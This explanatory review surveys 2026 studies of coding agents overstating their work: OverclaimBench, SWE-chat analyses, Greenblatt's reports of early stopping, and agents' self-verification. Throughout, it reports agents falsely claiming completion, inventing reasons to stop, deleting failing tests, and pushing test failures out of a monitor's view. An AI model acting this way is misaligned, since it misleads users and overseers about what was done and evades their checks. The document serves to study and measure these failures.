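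Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the false claim does not itself cause them to miss defects. The agents that disclosed gaps in their review missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%. But their readers knew that the review was partial and might have checked the rest themselves or sent the agent back, which a reader of a false claim has no reason to do.

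The ratio of 1.8 pools all five tasks, but some defects were harder to spot than others. Comparing results within each task would be fairer, because honest disclosures were more common in the proof review, where agents also had trouble recognizing the defects.

A model could open the right file and still give a misleading report. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for a sign-off, in some runs it restated the bad step correctly, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the one in the file.

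### Handing the reading to subagents

An agent with 519 files to read can divide them among subagents, which are other model instances that it starts, instructs and collects results from. The researchers tested whether this helps, using three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. They ran 600 reviews in which the agent had to use subagents and 600 in which it could not.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
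|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with an unread file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews that misled | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The paper concludes that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose, from 64.9% to 100% for Fable 5. But misleading reports fell by a third overall (last row, calculated from the paper's counts) because fewer reviews were incomplete, which gives developers a better reason to use subagents.

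The higher share of misleading reports among the remaining incomplete reviews may not mean that delegation made agents less honest. With subagents, agents finished many reviews they would otherwise have left incomplete, possibly including those with large, obvious gaps that they would have disclosed. An agent that misses three files out of 519 may not notice. Still, honest disclosures dropped from 66 to 12, and Sonnet 5 produced 48 misleading reports with subagents, compared with 45 without.

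Delegation also makes it harder to say what the main agent could have known. OverclaimBench counts a line as read if any subagent saw it, but the main agent writes the final report and may know what the subagents read only from what they told it. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Do the models know?

OverclaimBench counts a report as overclaiming if it conflicts with the agent's own record, whether the agent lied, lost track or never checked. It therefore does not show that models know their reports are misleading. The researchers also avoided questioning agents after a run, in case the questions revealed that it was a test. A natural next step would be to ask an agent to list the files it had not opened, since a correct list would show that the information was available to it.

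The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie or tell them to hide anything, so the agents wrote misleading reports without prompting from the user. Every model also disclosed a gap at least three times, which shows that they can report honestly on these tasks. These observations narrow the possible explanations for the other runs but do not settle what happened in them.

The paper offers two explanations, and neither requires the model to know that its report is misleading. One is that training rewards convincing reports. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behavior later. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only when the work became tedious.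 The researchers did not test either explanation.

OpenAI reported reducing its o3 model's false claims about its own actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. This remedy had limited effect, as the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps the training didn't carry over because admitting that a broken tool made a task impossible is different from admitting to skipping 85 files that the model could have read.

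### Overstated success in ordinary sessions

OverclaimBench's tasks are artificial, so its results are worth comparing with what agents do for real developers. Three studies have used *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of coding sessions from developers who agreed to have them logged, so their samples are not independent. The April 2026 release covered 205 code repositories, and 85% of its sessions came from Claude Code. By September the dataset had more than three times as many sessions, from 707 repositories, and Claude Code's share had fallen to 68.8%.

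In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 sessions for Transluce, an organization that builds tools for studying AI systems. Some came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, checked the sessions for overselling, which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. It flagged 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own.

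The judge rated far fewer cases severe, 1.8% and 0.1%. A severe case had to be either flagrant or consequential, for example because an untested change went live. In one case that Transluce rated severe, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not log in to see the page. It had written and deployed the link, and the user could check it by glancing at the screen.

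In another session, an agent was converting a set of tests and deleted one that kept failing. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary to the user read "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick. This is only one example, but it is better evidence that a model had the correct information than anything OverclaimBench measures.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had people check the claims in one report from each of 435 SWE-chat sessions against the log of the work up to that point. In 162 reports (37.2%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Of these reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two and 57 three or more.

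To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, they used a different sample, made up of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had backed down. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into eleven subtypes, and a few claims fit more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Calling unfinished work complete (110); promising behaviour under conditions the code does not handle (71); treating an intermediate result as proof that something works (56) |
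| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities (11); wrong account of what the agent did (13); wrong account of what a check found (21) |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source (3); wrong component (13); wrong version (12) |

Agents had done real work before making many of these claims. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong repository. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A third reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had examined the previous version.

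The selection probably favours mistakes that users notice. A user will see that a plugin hangs, but may never discover that the explanation for an earlier version's hang was wrong. The 69.3% therefore describes the false claims that users caught, which may not resemble the ones they missed.

After a misleading report was caught, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and 12.7 minutes of logged agent activity.

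Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into checkable claims, compares each with the log, looks for the four categories of error, and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

The published precision and recall figures can be converted into counts. Of the 2,356 claims that the annotators could settle, about 484 were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms. Asking the simple question caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. So a model with access to the log can find most of these errors if it checks claim by claim, though the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the list of error types. In one false alarm, an agent said an installation command had created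 a file. The annotators accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector required direct evidence of the file.

These results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because its designers also produced the labels, and the detector and labels could miss the same problems. The designers haven't tested whether its warnings help anyone make better decisions. They also caution that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

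### Thin reports

A report can also leave out most of the work without saying anything false. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched each claim in the final message to an action in the log, across 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. On average, the claims covered 9.4% of the actions.

The method would give a low figure for almost any readable report, because each claim can match at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and four claims can cover at most 6.8% of 59 actions. If an agent truthfully writes "I converted all forty files", the method counts one edit as reported and the other thirty-nine as omitted.

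A second measure has the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the final report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, with a median of 0.14, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But a reconstruction that listed only four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score just 0.13.

A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions is also a poor sign of bad work. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

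If an agent leaves nine of forty test files unconverted, a page of accurate detail that omits this fact is misleading, while a one-line report that includes it is thin but adequate. The undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench are misleading in the same way, because the user had asked for a review of the whole folder and an account of what the review covered.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared final reports with the plans agents had announced earlier. On average, agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps. Their reports were generally no closer to the plan than to the actual work, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the reports resembled the plan rather than the work.

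To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, editing and running commands. They took the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit and reports all three steps, falsely claiming that it ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

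The index tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index cannot be above zero. When an agent departs from its plan, the index can be above zero but doesn't have to be. In the sessions with the greatest departures, it was usually above zero, meaning that the reports were closer to the abandoned plan than to the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a coarse sequence of action types can't show how many of those reports were false.

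### Why the rates differ

The studies report many different figures for how often agents misreport their work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that the agent used fake evidence to claim success in 26% of failed runs.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
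| The same | All reviews, if incomplete and misleading | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| The same | Individual claims that were unfaithful | about 21% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| The same | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Sessions with any overselling | 5.7% |
| The same | Sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |
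| *Failure as a Process* | Failed runs with fabricated success | 26% |

The rate of false reports depends heavily on the denominator. OverclaimBench's 80.4% and the 26% of failed runs both exclude the runs that went well, so neither is the probability that the next report will be false. The two rates from Yang and colleagues come from largely the same reports, but one counts claims and the other counts reports, and a report with six claims has six chances to be wrong. If false claims had been scattered at random, around 70% of reports would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, so the errors cluster in a minority of reports, many of which contain several false claims.

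Severity matters even more, because Transluce's judge rated only about one in nineteen of the oversold SWE-chat sessions as severe. A company worried about untested code going live might reasonably use the severe rate of 1.8%, but the overall rate of 34.7% is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust a summary without checking it.

Yang and colleagues got a slightly higher rate than Transluce from the same dataset, even though they examined only one report per session and Transluce's judge considered everything the agent had told the user. Their broader definition may explain the difference. It included miscounted to-do items and mistaken explanations, whereas Transluce's judge assessed whether a reasonable user would be materially misled and whether the agent could easily have given an accurate account.

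Overselling rates also depend on the setting. Transluce used the same judge and rubric on both sets of sessions and found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in its own work. The tasks, models and users all differed, and the study does not separate their effects. OverclaimBench differs further, since its agents do long, tedious reviews with nobody to ask a follow-up question. Its agents also ran on newer models than most of SWE-chat's, but because the settings differ, its higher rates do not show that newer models are less honest.

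The choice of judge can change a result too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, but the human reader accepted 36%. So they concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims was probably higher than the resulting estimate of 35.3%.

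Transluce's judge was a stronger model with a much more detailed rubric, and the team compared its verdicts with hand labels for a small set of sessions. A second model challenged every severe verdict, which should have removed false alarms but could not recover cases the judge had missed. Transluce found omissions especially hard to detect, because the judge had to search a whole session for something that was not there. OverclaimBench can count omissions because its designers knew in advance which files the agent had to read.

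## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 stopping early on long tasks

OverclaimBench tests agents on a review that fits in one context window, but agents may also give up partway through larger jobs, which can run for many hours. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often skipped parts of large tasks, made up reasons to stop, and said they had finished. His account is one expert's experience with unusually hard tasks, and he gives no count of runs. Puzzlingly, his agents admitted that their work was unfinished as soon as he asked, whereas models tend to tell Terminus 2 that their unfinished work is complete.

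### What Greenblatt saw

Greenblatt ran the models for long stretches without intervening, often in a system where a planning agent hands out tasks to worker agents. When he gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loose specifications, the model fairly consistently left part of the work undone and then reported success. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, which no simple test could check. The final reports listed at length what the agent had done, sometimes with check marks, but left out the gaps or mentioned them in a way that was easy to miss.

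In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for an operation to finish, and to let him interrupt the program at various points. The agent planned both the conversion and the testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, built no way to interrupt it, and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent's report presented the leftover functions as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt told it to remove them, it did only part of the job and again did not mention what was missing.

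Instructions to be thorough often failed. Agents said they were short of time when there was no time limit, or listed a missing piece as future work. If Greenblatt gave them a budget, they used it as an excuse to stop. He eventually wrote a checklist for the agent to complete before exiting and enforced it with a stop hook. This is code in the harness that runs when an agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. To get past the hook, the agent had to state that it had done the whole task and checklist, and it sometimes did so when this was plainly untrue.

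He has also given agents an explicit stopping condition and seen them check it, find that they had not met it, and stop anyway. This happened when an agent had made no progress for a while, although it would have made more if it had continued.

Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before the window filled up. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often, but Greenblatt attributes most of that improvement to the larger window.

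His countermeasures mostly worked in the end, though they made the work slower and more bloated. One that helped was a planning agent that split the job into smaller tasks and issued new ones for anything missing. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps, but without one it often skipped parts again.

Greenblatt's tasks were near the limit of what the models could do, and many were outside ordinary programming and hard to check automatically. He expects the problem to be much rarer when a developer works closely with an agent on typical software. His work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so his comparison of it with Opus 4.5 is rough. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much of the failure came from misunderstanding the task and how much from not trying. Still, his agents' reports resemble the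 ones with undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench, which, unlike Greenblatt's account, counted runs.

### Why a model might stop early

Greenblatt and others have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. They differ on when early stopping should be most common.

| Explanation | When early stopping should be most common |
|---|---|
| Training penalizes long runs | After a lot of work or when progress stalls, whatever the size of the context window |
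| Training cuts runs off at the context limit | Just before the window fills up, at a point that moves with its size |
| Training tasks check only part of the work | On parts that automated tests rarely cover, even early in a run |
| The model guesses what the grader will test | When the model expects a shallow check |
| Pretraining taught the model how accounts of work end | After anything that reads like an ending, such as a passing test or a summary |
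| A long run offers many chances to stop | At any point, so more runs stop early as tasks get longer |

Developers can discourage waste by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token an agent uses. If the reward is *S − cn*, where *S* is the score for the work, *n* the number of tokens and *c* the penalty per token, continuing raises the expected reward only if the expected gain in *S* exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. Suppose another 100,000 tokens would raise an agent's chance of passing from 80% to 85%, but the penalty for them would be a tenth of the reward for passing. In training, the agent would get a higher expected reward by stopping, even though a user who has left it running overnight would prefer the higher chance of passing.

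Greenblatt thinks such penalties may have produced a habit strong enough to override instructions to keep going. The penalties would explain why agents stop when progress stalls. Training agents to break out of endless loops could have a similar effect, if being stuck for a while looks enough like being in a loop. But he infers the penalties from the models' behavior and does not know how Anthropic trained the models.

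The context limit is a better-documented pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reports that as models become more capable, their reinforcement-learning runs reach the end of the context window more often. A run that ends there may receive no reward, so an agent can score higher by submitting partial work just before the limit. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and keep working when it had plenty of room left. Along with other changes, this reduced what the company calls agentic "laziness", in which a model stops too soon, gives an incomplete answer or cuts corners.

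Opus 4.5 stopped where this explanation predicts, but Opus 4.6 had 300,000 to 500,000 tokens left when it stopped. Opus 4.6 may have carried over a habit from training with shorter context windows. Greenblatt's Opus 4.6 agents rarely got very close to the limit, partly because they stopped first, so he doesn't know whether the tendency to stop early would have been stronger there. Anthropic's engineers call a similar tendency "context anxiety".

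Unlike penalties and cutoffs, the way training tasks are graded could explain which parts of a task agents skip. Suppose a training task asks for ten features and tests seven. An agent that skips the other three gets full marks and uses fewer tokens. If a person or another model grades the work by reading it, the agent may even gain by leaving out a difficult part, because a grader is more likely to notice a failed attempt than an omission. Greenblatt tentatively blames this kind of grading for the models' habit of skipping the parts they were most likely to get wrong. But such grading alone would also lead agents to skip those parts in short runs, and he mostly saw the problem after an agent had done a lot of work.

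An agent could also guess what the grader will check and do only that. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) describes coding agents that reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, and stopped as soon as those passed, without covering edge cases or meeting the real requirement. In an example Fu takes from Google DeepMind, an agent that has to write a function first writes a test that the function returns an empty list when given an empty list. It then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The test passes, but the function is useless for any other input.

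The coding agents did just enough to satisfy the grader they had imagined. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agents didn't tamper with the tests, copy in the expected answers or exploit a flaw in the grader, so a monitor looking for cheating might find nothing wrong. According to Fu, the behavior tends to get worse as models get larger and more capable, and it improves a lot with a crude loop that sends the agent back to work or with training on better examples. Fu gives no figures for any of this.

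Some experimental evidence supports a link with training. Fu cites a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared successive versions of a model from a single training run. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed their grader wanted, even when users or developers wanted something else.

A model can think about its grader and still do its job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. Anthropic also translated the model's internal activations into text and, in about 5% of sampled episodes, found signs of unprompted thoughts about a grader that the model had not written down. Yet Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. In one episode,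 an early version considered what a grader might look for in a social media post and concluded that the grader would check for exactly what the user had asked for, including no hashtags. Guessing what a grader will check would lead a model to stop early only if it expected a shallow check.

Early stopping may also come from pretraining, when the model learned to predict text. Accounts of successful projects often end with a passing test and a summary, so after a long record of work, such an ending may be the most likely continuation even if the work is unfinished. When several agents share a project, Greenblatt has seen one agent write in the notes that the whole project is complete and later agents keep accepting this despite evidence to the contrary. The pretraining explanation could account for this. To test it, researchers could delete claims of completion from the record and see whether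 agents work for longer. They could also check whether models that have had little reinforcement learning stop early, since explanations based on penalties or grading would not predict that.

Finally, an agent may stop early because a long task gives it many chances to. Wrongly stopping ends the run, while wrongly continuing only wastes some time, because the agent can stop at the next opportunity. If an agent wrongly stops with probability *p* at each of *n* points, the chance that it stops early is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance at each of 50 points, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. With 100 points it is 87%. So an agent that rarely stops early on short tasks could often do so on long ones, even if its error rate at each point is the same.

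Opus 4.5 does not fit this pattern well, because Greenblatt often saw it stop right at the end of the context window. If the 50 points came at even intervals through the window, 18% of runs would stop in the first fifth and only 8% in the last fifth, because more than half would have stopped before then. Greenblatt also doubts that random error explains most of what he saw because agents stopped early despite strong instructions to be thorough. If they made mistakes in both directions, he would expect some to be absurdly thorough, but he saw none.

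Repeated chances to stop could still amplify any of the other causes. If a length penalty raised the chance of wrongly stopping at each of the 50 points from 0.5% to 2%, the share of runs stopping early would rise from 22% to 64%. This may be partly why Greenblatt's planning agent helped. When it issued new tasks for the missing work, a wrong decision to stop no longer ended the project.

### What models say when asked

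When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically told him at once that it had not. Other direct questions had a similar effect. One agent used a script to set up computers and said the job was done, although the script had printed errors. When he found that the machines did not work and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed. Another agent built a dataset of multi-step questions and showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked if there were any issues, it immediately pointed out that the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps.

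The difference from Terminus 2 may be partly due to who questions the agent. In Terminus 2, the harness sends the "are you sure?" message, while Greenblatt's question came from a person. He found that agents responded to even a hint from a human user, but often made excuses when another AI pointed out missing work. His stop hook is most comparable to Terminus 2's check because it also required the agent to state that it had finished. Models that would admit to Greenblatt that work was missing sometimes falsely stated to the hook that they had finished.

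The wording of the question may matter too. "Are you sure?" asks the model to confirm a decision it has just made, while Greenblatt's question mentions the instructions, which gives the model something to compare with its work. But a user who asks whether a task is complete may also sound doubtful, and the model may say no because it thinks the user expects that answer. Studies found that older chat models often retracted correct answers when users challenged them. An O'Reilly article (2026), citing a 2023 Anthropic paper, links this agreeableness, called sycophancy, to training on human preferences. Newer models can still do this. In Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that an internal feature it labels "not legitimate" became active when the model gave up a correct claim after a user objected.

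Greenblatt has seen a milder version. When he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one. Once, it repeatedly asked him where the issue was, although there was none.

Greenblatt does not report how often models said they had finished when they really had, so it is unclear how much he could learn from a model saying it had not. However, a user can check a specific admission. When Greenblatt asked whether the agent had really converted his program to asynchronous code, it correctly said that it had not.

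The two questions also come at different times. Terminus 2 displays its question just after the model declares the task complete, and a yes ends the run. Greenblatt asked once the agent had stopped. If training rewarded agents for finishing sooner, they could have learned to answer yes to Terminus 2's question without any change in how they answer a user afterwards. Researchers could separate these effects by using the same finished and unfinished runs and varying who asks the question, how it is worded and when it is asked.

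The results would help show whether agents stop early because they think they have finished or because they are inclined to stop. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished needs better information, such as a copy of the instructions or a test that fails. More information would do little to help an agent that has just found its stopping condition unmet and stops anyway. An immediate, specific admission also suggests that the agent had the information it needed. But Greenblatt leaves open whether the agent was using that information when it wrote its report, or compared its work with the instructions only when the question prompted it to.

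The system card for Opus 4.8, a later model, includes comments from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had asked to compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft could be more explicit about a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. It also mentioned reported evidence from Opus 4.8's internals that the model was aware of the shortcut. Such evidence would suggest that the early stopping came from the model's disposition, but this account is an AI system's brief summary of what Anthropic's staff had said.

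In the O'Reilly article, a software developer describes using Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to manage an open-source project with no deadline. The developer had told the agent to fix everything in the current release, but it kept proposing to move fixes to a later release that nobody had planned, even after repeatedly admitting to this behavior. It had not forgotten the rule against postponing work, since in one message it quoted the rule accurately and still listed items it considered acceptable to postpone.

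When the developer asked what it meant by "carry-forward", the agent admitted that it had been inventing a future release to defer work to. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. A search of about six weeks of chat history found more than a dozen such incidents, five of which directly contradicted the rule.

Both Greenblatt and the developer distrust a model's explanation of why it stopped. A model can reread the transcript to see what it did, but it can't inspect the causes of its behavior, so it may make up a plausible explanation. When Greenblatt questioned an agent about its invented time constraints, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He considers such an answer little better than another model's guess from the same transcript.

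### Is early stopping misalignment?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it does not try to do what its developers or users want. Greenblatt calls Opus 4.5 and 4.6 misaligned in "a mundane behavioral sense". He suspects that training gave them a jumble of habits that make work look successful, which he calls apparent-success-seeking. He does not think they have coherent hidden goals or sabotage work on purpose. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he accepts that the comparison has limits. He worries most that people will soon have to hand AI safety research over to models, because in that field it is hard to tell good work from work that only looks good.

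Some who dispute the label attribute the behavior to a lack of ability, which companies have commercial reasons to fix. Others find the behavior reassuring compared with what safety researchers had feared, because the models generally admit their failures when asked and do not scheme to hide them. Another objection concerns the comparison with a colleague. A manager would be more forgiving of a hundred new employees who each oversold their work once than of one dishonest employee who did it a hundred times, and separate runs of a model are more like the new employees. This defense does not apply to the Cowork agent, which went back to postponing work after admitting what it was doing.

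Greenblatt disagrees with the argument that a tendency to stop makes AI safer by making a system less likely to pursue a task to a dangerous extreme. He does not think the tendency adds much risk by itself, but he takes it as a sign that training rewards the wrong things. He also notes that models try extremely hard on difficult tasks whose results are easy to check. A habit of abandoning tedious, vaguely specified work would not restrain them on those tasks.

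Claude models also sometimes do too much. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which the model took reckless, excessive measures to complete a difficult task. When one user told Opus 4.6 that he would run a job himself, it prepared to launch the job anyway. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, a May 2026 paper cited in the O'Reilly article, tested agents on 200 coding tasks that required no changes. The agents made unwanted changes 35% to 65% of the time.

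Stopping too soon and doing too much may have the same cause. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft of the O'Reilly article, suggested that the model "can't leave a loop open". On this view, the Cowork agent moved bugs to an imaginary release so that they would no longer count as open. An agent that makes an unnecessary edit may likewise be closing something it should have left alone. If so, only telling the agent to be more persistent may reduce abandoned tasks but increase unwanted changes.

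It is reasonable to call an agent misaligned if it finds its stopping condition unmet and stops anyway, but not if it misread a vague request. Greenblatt often could not tell which had happened.

### OpenAI's models and later versions of Claude

Greenblatt worked mostly with Anthropic's models. Some people told him that Codex was less sloppy and oversold its work less, but was also less competent on loosely specified tasks. He suspects these differences are related, because Anthropic may train more on tasks that are hard to grade, which would make its models better at them but also reward work that only looks good. In *GPT 5.5*, an early assessment of newer models, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly preferred GPT-5.5 for well-specified requests and Claude Opus 4.7 for open-ended ones. On OverclaimBench, however, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models disclosed unread files less often than any of the three Claude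 models.

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He was more confident of large improvements in unjustified early stopping than in overselling. But he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree about what good work is.

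At the time, he guessed from public documents that Mythos Preview behaved somewhat, but not hugely, better than Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* later pointed out that ten pages of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 describe failings of Mythos Preview similar in spirit to those he had reported.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 show clearer progress. In one, the model had to summarize a coding session containing problems a user would probably miss, such as a feature the agent never built. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Another test checked whether a model would trace a value through several files of misleading code instead of guessing. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7, the next best, was wrong 25% of the time. However, Anthropic describes these evaluations as simple and relatively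 short, and expects such failures to be most common in long runs. In the summary test, the model also summarized a session it had not produced itself.

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release still complained about early stopping. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told the user to go to bed. In one run recorded by Anthropic, a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent Opus 4.8 back to work if it saw evidence that tests were not passing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this check and reasoned that some of the failing tests did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes that the second model read. Anthropic says such cases were very rare.

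Anthropic's reports on later models are mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives the model the best scores to date on the company's automated behavior audit, but also describes a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

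These results do not show whether Greenblatt's forecast is correct. His forecast was about tasks that would be as hard for future models as his own tasks were for Opus 4.6, whereas a fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve. Opus 5 still left most of OverclaimBench's long reviews incomplete.

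## Why agents' own checks pass faulty work

Some agents stop early even though they can say what is missing, while others stop because their faulty work passed their own checks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of ten agents' own checks with grades for their first complete solutions. The agents almost always ran a check, but when it showed no error, the solution was correct only about half the time. Other studies suggest this happens because agents often test something easier than the task, or repeat the same misreading of the task when they check their work.

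### Grading the first complete solution

A benchmark normally grades only the final result of a run. The agent may have checked and changed its work several times before then, so the grade does not show whether an earlier check was right. Luo and colleagues went back to the first point in each run when the agent had a complete solution, meaning one that attempted the whole task and could have been submitted, whether or not it was correct.

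The researchers ran ten models under Terminus 2, three times each on all 89 tasks in the repaired edition of Terminal-Bench. Three judge models read each run without seeing its grade and marked the tool call that completed the agent's first solution. The judges also recorded whether the agent then gathered evidence about the solution, and what that evidence showed. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked call in a fresh container, then ran the benchmark's hidden tests there. The replay worked in 98% of cases.

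In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It wrote its first full proof and ran the proof checker, which rejected one line. The agent realized it had applied a rule in the wrong direction and rewrote the line, and the checker then found no errors. The hidden tests failed the first version and passed the last, so the agent's check had caught a real error.

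| Measure | What it counts | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Errors detected | Faulty solutions for which the check showed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Error signals correct | Solutions with an error signal that were in fact faulty | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Correct work passed | Correct solutions for which the check showed no error | 90.25% | 87–93% |
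| Passes correct | Solutions that passed the check and were in fact correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Errors repaired | Detected errors that the agent fixed by the end of the run | 49.36% | 24–76% |

The false-accept rate, which is the share of faulty work that a check passes, was therefore just under 39%.

The judges counted an error as detected if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it. The unrepaired errors therefore include some that the agent never noticed, as well as those it could not fix. The judges classified only the first round of checking, up to the first repair.

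The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. On 20 runs that people had labelled, the judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%. In 74% of runs, all three judges agreed on where the first complete solution appeared, and in 85% they agreed on what the checks showed.

### What a pass is worth

At these average rates, about 32 of every 100 first solutions are correct and 68 are faulty. The agents' checks pass 29 of the correct solutions and 26 of the faulty ones, so 53% of the solutions that pass are correct. (Luo and colleagues' figure is slightly lower because they averaged each model's own percentage.) The checks show errors in the other 45 solutions, 42 of which are faulty.

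A pass is so unreliable partly because most first attempts are wrong. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been correct, the same checks would have passed 72 of them and 8 of the 20 faulty ones, so 90% of passes would have been right. In both cases, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by about 2.3 (the 90% pass rate for correct work divided by the 39% pass rate for faulty work), so the odds after a pass depend on the odds before it.

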